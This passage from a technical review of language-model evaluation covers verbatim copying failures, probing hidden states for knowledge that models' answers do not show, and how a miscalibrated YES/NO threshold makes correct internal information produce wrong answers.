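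Changing the positional encoding gives more direct evidence. Wen and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in this respect. Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, assigns each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, the right symbol is always one row up at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. They then fine-tuned the models on lopsided strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The models with 1.4 billion parameters copied this share of such strings correctly:

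| Approximate length | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The models' average scores on common-sense questions were similar, at 45.9% with RoPE and 46.8% with 2D-RoPE. The encoding therefore strongly affects how well copying carries over to longer strings. The results for recursive strings are less reliable, because the paper reports 87.3% in its main results and 1.8% in its appendix for what appears to be the same 2D-RoPE model at the longest length.

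### Long runs of one character

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on random letters, on strings of runs averaging about 100 letters, and on the extreme case of one repeated letter, with 50 trials for each kind and length. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long repetitive strings they often stopped early or wrote far too much. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) cites two of these failures, in which Qwen3.5 was given 300 identical characters to copy and wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in the other.

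The context account predicts both results. A random string of 300 letters has about a 90% chance of containing no repeated four-letter sequence, so matching on four letters nearly always finds the right place. In a run of 300 "a"s, every context looks the same. Writing another "a" is easy, but stopping at the right point requires a count, which the last few letters don't provide.

A tester who used only random strings would conclude that these models copy almost perfectly, but testing only long runs might suggest that they can't copy 300 characters. Copying a random string requires a model to find its place from context, while copying a long run requires it to keep count.

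Attention makes counting identical tokens difficult. A weighted average of identical values is the same whatever the weights, so a first-layer head gets the same result whichever "a" it attends to. The string's length can still affect how much attention the marker at the start receives. If a head weighted the marker and every letter equally, the marker's share would be 1/301 after 300 letters and 1/302 after 301. The difference is about 0.00001, which rounding can erase.

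Guo and colleagues prove that, in one class of transformers, once a run of the same letter is long enough, rounding makes the logits exactly the same with or without one more letter. When such a model copies a very long run, it either makes a mistake before the end or keeps writing the same letter until it reaches its length limit. Making the model wider doesn't prevent this.

The proof applies to models that encode position only by adjusting attention scores, where the adjustment stops changing beyond some distance. It also assumes that the model adds up attention one token at a time with limited precision. The proof doesn't cover RoPE models, so it doesn't explain why current models overrun. But the small RoPE models that Guo and colleagues trained also failed on long runs, even at lengths they had seen in training.

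One remedy for miscopying is to encode each position's distance from a marker as a set of remainders after division by small primes. For position 300, the remainders for 5, 7, 11 and 13 are 0, 6, 3 and 1. For position 301, they are 1, 0, 4 and 2. The combination doesn't repeat for 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions, and neighbouring positions are easy to tell apart. Small models trained with this encoding copied almost perfectly up to about that length, well beyond the lengths they were trained on. Their accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply just beyond 5,005, which is good evidence that they were copying by position.

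### Drifting within a passage and running past its end

Ordinary documents are less repetitive, but models miscopy them too. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built a benchmark in which a model has to find a passage in a longer text and reproduce it exactly. The texts are contracts, scientific articles, Python code and files containing random keys like those used to log in to servers. These are the percentages of exact answers for three of the models:

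| Task | Test items | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the task | GPT-4.1-nano | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 141 | 16 | 96 | 33 | 56 |
| Scientific passages | 145 | 77 | 94 | 80 | 77 |
| Code | 229 | 80 | 98 | 66 | 97 |
| Random keys | 250 | 67 | 90 | 81 | 99 |

Poor copying probably isn't the main cause of the low scores on contracts. DeepSeek copied 99% of the random keys, where a model can predict the next character only from the original. In the contract task, the model must also decide where each clause begins and ends, and put the clauses in a set format. Fine-tuning on 658 examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16% to 96%, and the model seems more likely to have learned what to include than how to copy.

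The wording of the instruction also affects the score. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased it but kept the same scientific passages, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 77% to 56%.

Models make two main kinds of error when copying a passage. In a drift, the model replaces a token in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative. For example, one model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in a random key. In an overrun, the model continues past the end of the passage. Models sometimes stop too early instead. One stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, apparently because a full stop is a plausible place to end.

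Zhang and colleagues compared the logit of the next token in the original with the highest logit of any other token at each step in Qwen3-8B. When the model copied correctly, the original's token usually had a much higher logit. In drifts, its logit was typically slightly lower than the other token's. In overruns, it was often slightly higher at the point where the model should have stopped. Errors therefore cluster where the two logits are close, and a small change to the logits could reverse many of them.

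CopyGen uses small trained networks to adjust the logits during copying, without changing the model's weights. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on random keys from 67% to 90%, while adding 1 to the original token's lead raised it only to 71%. Narrow margins occur both in the middle of passages and at their true ends, so a fixed rule that corrects drifts also makes the model more likely to continue past the end. CopyGen's networks do better because they also use the model's hidden states.

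### How small errors add up

Exact match gives no credit for a copy with one wrong character, so a long copy needs extremely high accuracy at every step. If e_t is the probability of an error at token t when everything before it is right, the chance of a perfect copy of n tokens is

$$P(\text{perfect}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - e_t)$$

If the probability of an error is the same at every step, this becomes the accuracy per token raised to the power n:

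| Accuracy per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 67% |

Small differences in per-token accuracy become large differences in how often a model copies a long string perfectly. A model with 99.9% accuracy per token would copy 37% of 1,000-token strings perfectly, while one with 99.99% would copy 90% of them.

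These figures hold only if errors are independent and equally likely at every token, but the margins in Qwen3-8B suggest that some tokens are much more likely to be miscopied than others. Errors also tend to cluster, because the model reads its own earlier output. Kutomanov describes experiments by Amit and colleagues on more than 50 models, in which about half of the later parts of an answer were correct when 15% of the earlier parts were wrong.

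When errors cluster, perfect copies are more common than the table suggests. An average accuracy of 99.9% means one error per 1,000 tokens on average. If errors came in bursts of 20, only about 1 in 20 copies of that length would contain any, and the other 95% would be perfect. A tester therefore can't use average accuracy alone to work out how many copies are perfect.

A model that loses its place while copying is likely to produce a burst of errors. Kutomanov had seven models copy meaningless sequences of words while replacing some or all of the words according to a list of rules, then aligned each answer with the correct text to separate lost places from other errors. In the least affected model, the estimated odds of losing its place were about 100 times higher when it had to replace every word than when replacements were rarest. The increase was far larger in the other models. This could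 be because a model finds its place by matching the words it has just written to the original, and replaced words no longer match. Kutomanov didn't test that explanation.

### Copying numbers into code

The chance of an error may also grow with length, in which case results on short strings overstate how well a model copies long ones. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to write Python code containing 100, 300 or 500 given numbers, each with 28 digits. They used two prompts and collected 2,200 answers for each length. A number counted as present if its exact digits appeared anywhere in the code. All the numbers were present in 41% of the answers when there were 100 numbers, and in none of the answers when there were 300 or 500.

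The best model, gpt-oss-120b, included every number in all of its roughly 200 answers at the shortest length. With 300 numbers, it never produced a perfect copy, and its answers contained 74% of the numbers on average. If errors were independent and equally likely at every length, its record at the shortest length would imply perfect copies of 300 numbers at least 95% of the time.

A length limit in the test set-up may cause much of this. When given 300 numbers, the model included at most 269 of them in an answer, and when given 500, at most 271. These similar maximums suggest that the answers were cut off at about the same point. Haque and colleagues consider this possible but can't confirm it without the lengths of the answers. A limit on the answer alone wouldn't explain why 56.5% of answers to the 500-number lists contained none of the numbers, though a limit that also cut off part of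 the prompt might. Until someone repeats the test with a generous limit, the complete failure on longer lists is weak evidence about the model's ability to copy.

Haque and colleagues recommend having ordinary software copy and check the data, for example by storing it in a separate file, but they didn't test this. A program that reads a string from a file can copy it exactly at any length. But if the model has to type the string into the program, it is still copying token by token and can make the same errors. A test of copying with code tools would therefore need to record whether the program read the string from a file or the model typed it in.

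## Whether a model holds information its answers do not show

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the right information, or it may have that information in its hidden states and still write something else. CopyGen, which corrected copying errors partly by using the model's hidden states, suggests that the second case is common enough to look for. Researchers usually check for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from hidden states.

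### How to build and test a probe

To find out whether a model's hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a researcher can:

1. Give the model many questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer, and save the hidden state at the last token.
2. Label each hidden state "right" or "wrong".
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state, leaving the model itself unchanged.
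4. Test the classifier on new questions, including questions of a different kind.

Most probes use logistic regression:

$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1 and 0.5, the weights were 2 and −1, and b were 0, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 82%. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

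A probe's accuracy is the share of new labels it predicts correctly. Many papers instead report AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high value means a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers is enough to predict the label. A low value is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it.

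### Early comparisons of probes and answers

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared linear probes with the answers of two older models on three sets of questions. These are the percentages correct:

| Questions | GPT2-XL, answers | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (school science) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
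| CREAK (true or false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers every time. Some researchers had likened such gaps to deception, but CREAK was the only dataset with many cases where the probe was confident and right while the model was confident and wrong, and the probes also made many errors there. On the other datasets, most disagreements arose when the probe or the model was unsure. Combining GPT-J's answers with the probe's predictions raised accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, so the answers also contained information that the probe missed.

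On CREAK, the models' answers were hardly better than guesses. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment. They found no striking difference with a few other formats, but thought a better template probably existed. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, which the models were not given. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

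Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and probed the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, probing these tokens gave an AUC of 0.85 for one Mistral model, compared with 0.71 for probing the end of the response. The best measure based on the model's output reached 0.75. For a Llama model, the probe's lead over the best output-based measure was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

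Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong or answered inconsistently. The probe chose only from the model's own answers, so in these cases the model could produce the right answer but didn't favour it.

### Right answers that a model almost never writes

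Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to measure hidden knowledge and expressed knowledge on the same scale. They define knowledge of a fact by how well some scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. With two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's results were:

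| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 | 0.25 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct when asked | 5 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better than all three output-based methods for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output-based method's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

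For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't simply have learned which answers the model tends to write. Its training examples of right answers were the model's top choices, so a probe that had learned this would have ranked a never-written answer low. Gekhman and colleagues also removed training questions that overlapped with the test.

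A probe can rank answers perfectly even when it rates every one of them as more likely wrong than right. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% probability of being right and "Volvo" only 8%. A 50% cut-off would have rejected both, yet K is 1 because every wrong answer scored even lower.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the tester reads the output. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as requiring a probe to beat every possible output-based method, but they tried three, with one wording per question. Llama's gap was small largely because Llama judged proposed answers well when asked, and a better judging prompt might shrink the gap for the other models. In a different test, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found most of the supposedly hidden knowledge in the output logits.

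Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the reference answer was added wherever the samples lacked it. Repeated sampling with that prompt therefore failed to produce many of the correct answers that the probe could recognise.

### Common misconceptions and ordinary questions

The advantage of probes depends heavily on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Probes reached an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97. On four of the models, output-based methods reached only 0.44 to 0.64.

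On three ordinary benchmarks, a simple classifier on Qwen2-7B's hidden states had almost no advantage over the model's own judgement of whether a proposed answer was true. The classifier had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for the model's judgement. On TruthfulQA, the classifier's AUC was 0.93 and the model's was 0.48. Cho and colleagues explain that the model asserts misconceptions confidently, so its output probabilities reflect the misconception rather than whether the answer is correct.

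The TruthfulQA probes may detect something narrower than truth. When Cho and colleagues tested them on the three ordinary benchmarks, the average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, but its weights pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of the TruthfulQA probes. One possible explanation is that the TruthfulQA probes detect whether an answer resembles a popular myth, which would not help with most other questions.

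Training probes on several datasets together raised their average AUC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-trained models. Orgad and colleagues had found that probes rarely outperformed logit-based measures on a new task unless it required skills similar to those of the training task. Testing a probe only on questions like those in its training set can therefore mislead researchers about what it detects.

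### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

With enough training examples, a powerful probe can learn to compute the answer from hidden states that encode only the question. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained new probes to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag.

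| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network was so good at memorising that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what information ELMo holds.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in this check make an unnatural task, because each word always keeps the same tag, even a word such as "love" that can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that had looked the most selective on other tests got 74.5% of the random tags right, so it would have looked the least selective on this check.

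A control task also can't rule out that the probe is doing an easy calculation itself. Suppose a model's hidden state contains the numbers 23 and 34, each in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A linear probe trained to predict their total can add them, even if the model never does. The probe would fail on a control task with random totals, so it would appear selective.

Simpler classifiers offer some reassurance that correctness probes don't work out the facts themselves. Cho and colleagues averaged the hidden states of right and wrong answers separately, then classified new answers by which average was closer. After reducing the hidden states to a few dimensions, they found that this rule did about as well as a trained probe. Such a simple rule can work out little by itself, although it can still pick up any feature that separates the two groups.

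### Signals from the question or its wording

Length is one such feature, but Cho and colleagues found that it alone gave an AUC of just 0.54, and their probe still reached 0.926 on rephrased answers. Question difficulty is a more serious problem for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states, and these did about as well as probes trained on the model's own hidden states. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe could do well just by recognising hard questions.

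Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem of differences in question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a worked solution would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. States from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by identifying which step a state came from. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same step and trained new probes on them. The original probes' AUC was higher by an average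 of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so their predictions relied on more than the step.

Probe results, like ordinary test scores, can depend on the wording of a prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average hidden state on ordinary-looking prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël kept the task text the same and tried 36 combinations of wording around it. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Adding wordings considerably improved the comparison between models, while adding test items barely helped.

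### Information that is present but not used

Hidden states can contain information left over from earlier processing that has no effect on the answer. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers need to change the hidden states and see how the output changes. One early method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the hidden states and measures the change in behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the method's control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

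In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B by splitting the model's hidden states into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

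Even the influential features didn't act as a simple switch between truth and falsehood. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy didn't improve.

Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model was writing, a method called steering. In Qwen2-7B, pushing towards "right" reduced the error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and pushing towards "wrong" raised it to 61%. Adding random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The direction therefore influences the answers, but the improvement is much smaller than the probe's AUC of 0.94 on this benchmark might suggest.

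In another test, Cho and colleagues erased the direction from the hidden states, and the probe's AUC fell to about 0.5. This shows that the probe depended on the direction, but not that the model did, because they did not measure the model's answers.

A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects. Some hidden states in its middle layers affected the count, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the same positions, but changing those hidden states had no effect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks or doesn't use the information.

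### Hidden states when the wording changes

Correct answers can also differ in how firmly the hidden states support them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models about 4,411 facts and maths problems, varying the wording, format, context and language. For each item, they measured how far these changes moved the hidden state just before the answer. They removed the shift that each change caused across all items, then compared the remaining movement with the typical distance between different items.

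Among the items that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, those with more stable hidden states stayed correct 83.8% of the time under changes not used to measure stability, compared with 66.3% for those with less stable hidden states. Larger models weren't always more stable. Average accuracy rose from 78.4% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 81.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version, but the stability score fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

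Stability may partly reflect how familiar an item is. Shi and colleagues tried to predict which answers would change, using the model, the type of question and the kind of change to the prompt. Adding the movement of the hidden state raised the AUC by only 0.012, so checking whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded is still the more direct test.

They also copied the hidden state from the original question into a run with the altered one. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the copied state came from a different item. Around the middle of the model, the figures were 38% and 36%. But a hidden state from the late layers may already contain the answer the model is about to write. Copying it therefore comes close to supplying the answer, and the result doesn't show that the altered question had produced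 the right information by itself.

### Judging capability when the answer fails and the probe succeeds

If a probe passes these checks, a wrong answer is less likely to be due to missing information, which can help a tester decide what to try next. For the Volvo question, sampling more answers would probably be a poor choice, because the model gave "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. Asking the model to judge proposed answers is more promising, because in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tested, ranking answers by the models' judgements worked better than ranking them by how likely the models were to write them.

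But a successful probe doesn't show that the model can do the task. In these experiments, researchers supplied the labels and often the right answer too, so the probe only had to recognise an answer that the model would have had to find. The information may also be only part of what the task requires. If a model miscopies a run of 300 letters, a probe might still be able to read the run's length from the model's hidden states, but the model would also need to use that length to stop in the right place.

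Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability only if the model itself succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. A probe's success doesn't meet that requirement, because the probe is a separate classifier with its own training. Researchers can use the probe's results to look for a new prompt, or a change to the hidden states, that leads the model to write the right answer. If they find one, the model's success would be evidence of capability, provided the prompt or change didn't supply the answer.

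## How correct internal information turns into a wrong answer

When a question has only two possible answers, the steps from a model's hidden state to its answer are simple enough to follow with arithmetic. Sometimes a single badly placed threshold causes the entire error.

### From hidden state to YES or NO

Suppose the last hidden state h(x) for question x is (1, 2), the output embedding of YES is (1, 0.5) and that of NO is (−0.5, 1). Multiplying the hidden state by each embedding, number by number, and adding up the results gives a logit of 1 + 1 = 2.0 for YES and −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for NO. The difference between them, 0.5, is the margin. Subtracting the two embeddings first gives the same number:

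$$m(x) = u \cdot h(x), \qquad u = u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}$$

Here u is (1.5, −0.5), so the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

If the model may write only YES or NO and uses greedy decoding, it writes YES when the margin (the YES logit minus the NO logit) is positive and NO when it is negative. Margins of 0.01 and 10 both produce YES, so the written answer doesn't show how large the margin was.

The lost information can be all that matters. Take six invented questions, three of which should get a YES:

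| Right answer | Margin | Written answer | Margin minus 4 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 5.1 | YES | 1.1 | YES |
| YES | 4.6 | YES | 0.6 | YES |
| YES | 4.2 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| NO | 3.7 | YES | −0.3 | NO |
| NO | 3.0 | YES | −1.0 | NO |
| NO | 2.4 | YES | −1.6 | NO |

The model answers YES every time and gets half the questions right, no better than guessing. But every question that should get a YES has a higher margin than every question that should get a NO. If we pair each YES question with each NO question, the margin ranks all 9 pairs correctly, so its AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 1. Subtracting 4 from every margin preserves the ranking and makes all six answers right.

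The average margin here is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the offset, which is the distance of the average above zero, is about 4.2 standard deviations. Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, where sensitivity is how well an observer's evidence separates two kinds of case and the criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes.

### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

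Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found nearly this pattern in a real model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B 600 sets of premises built on 30 logical structures. Each set appeared once with a conclusion that follows from it and once with a conclusion made wrong by a single edit, usually adding or removing a negation. The prompt asked the model to say in one word whether the conclusion follows.

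The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more wrong conclusions, and reversing the order of the answer options changed nothing. A tester who saw only its answers would conclude that it can't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

A probe trained only on other logical structures told them apart with an AUC of 0.96. The margin reached an AUC of 0.89 without any training, so most of what the probe found was already in the logits. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

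Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Answering YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

Some of the signal has little to do with logic. Without the premises, a probe could still identify wrong conclusions with an AUC of 0.82, probably because many of them sound implausible on their own. But when the wrong conclusion only swapped the roles of the same words, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. This suggests that the model does use the premises, but the AUC of 0.96 overstates how well it checks the logic.

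Larger models in the same family had better-placed thresholds:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on the free-form logic questions, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the scoring rule counted them as wrong. Of the remaining replies, 93.7% were correct.

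The offset also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC changed much less. In the other 30, the labels were arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With these labels and one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Moving the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking.

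### Correcting a preference for one answer

Label bias is a model's general preference for one answer. Researchers had ways of correcting it before anyone linked it to probes. One method, contextual calibration, replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", measures which answer the model prefers, and removes that preference from its real answers. It raised the 0.6B model's accuracy only to 55.9%, because different placeholders gave very different estimates of that preference.

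Real questions make a better reference. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages the log-probability of each answer over 100 sample questions, with each answer correct equally often, and subtracts these averages from the model's scores on new questions. With two answers, this is the same as subtracting the average margin, which would correct all six invented questions above. On yes-or-no reading questions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions started at 86.6% and gained 2.1 points. On the four-option questions of MMLU, neither version gained more than half a point in any subject area.

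A correction worked out for one prompt rarely works as well for another. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied 624 corrections to a different prompt format, only 65 kept at least 80% of their benefit.

Centring the margins also assumes that the tester knows how often each answer is right. If only 10 of 100 conclusions were valid, a threshold at the median would still produce 50 YES answers. Even with a perfect ranking, 40 of them would be wrong and accuracy would be 60%.

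Many companies don't let users see the logits, but some let them add a constant to the logits of chosen tokens. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to move the threshold. The tester adds 50 to the logits of both answers, so that the model will almost certainly write one of them, and then subtracts a smaller amount from the positive answer. With 4 subtracted from YES, the written answer shows whether the margin between YES and NO is above 4. Repeating the question with other amounts narrows down the margin.

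### Few-shot examples as a shift of threshold

Worked examples in the prompt can have much the same effect as a fitted threshold. When Villuri and colleagues showed the 0.6B model four examples before each question, its accuracy rose to 81.9%. The offset fell from 4.6 standard deviations to almost exactly zero, while the margin's AUC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. Harding and Sharadin suggested that examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the intended task. Here, the margin's AUC of 0.88 without examples shows that the model was already assessing the conclusions.

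The rank correlation between the margins with and without the examples was 0.79, so the examples changed the order of some items as well as shifting the margins. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve with the original margins, so the reasoning must have improved the ranking.

Examples in a prompt can also bias a model toward one answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed six small models eight animal descriptions, all labelled "cat", then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but 0% with eight "cat" labels. In one of the models, the middle layers favoured the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it. Standard corrections for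 label bias still left a gap of 40 points, so a constant bias toward one label doesn't fully explain the failure.

Even balanced examples may leave a model with a strong preference for one answer. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), models saw one example of each class and then had to recognise a type of verb phrase. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 88% of the real cases but rejected only 29% of the similar-looking false ones. Qwen 2.5 14B recognised 49% of the real cases and rejected all of the false ones. Testers can see this kind of preference if they report accuracy separately for each class, but not from an overall score alone.

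### Telling an offset from a missing answer

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the margin with a probe:

| What is wrong | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin is informative but offset | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Only the probe is informative | Near 0.5 | High | Changing how the model uses its hidden states |
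| Neither is informative | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that relies on these hidden states |

If only the probe is informative, the hidden states contain the answer but the direction u does not capture it, so the information does not affect the margin. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, adjust the hidden states as the model answers to align its predictions with what probes find there. This improved accuracy more than earlier methods of the same kind did. But probes are trained on labelled answers, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the model.

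In a maze task, neither measure found much correct internal information. An ant starts at the point (0, 0) and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the coordinates alone could not reveal which positions were wrong. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.59 and 0.70, so the model seems to have worked out part of the answer.

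The result for longer paths covers only what the model can do without writing out intermediate steps. A prompt that asked it to write down the ant's position after each move would let it compute more before answering. Villuri and colleagues don't report trying such a prompt on this task, though they take the result to mean that no repair would work.

There is also evidence against earlier claims about hidden knowledge. When models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging given ones, probes of their hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were right. But a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did at least as well. With carefully checked labels, the classifier's AUC for the 4B model was 0.95 or more, compared with about 0.83 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be identified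 from the text alone.

This is a good reason to include such a baseline in any study that probes freely written answers, such as the one by Orgad and colleagues. It doesn't refute their results, because a wrong answer to a trivia question is usually a complete name that looks much like the right one. An offset doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' findings either, because they compared rankings, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change a ranking.

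### Causal questions that contradict common sense

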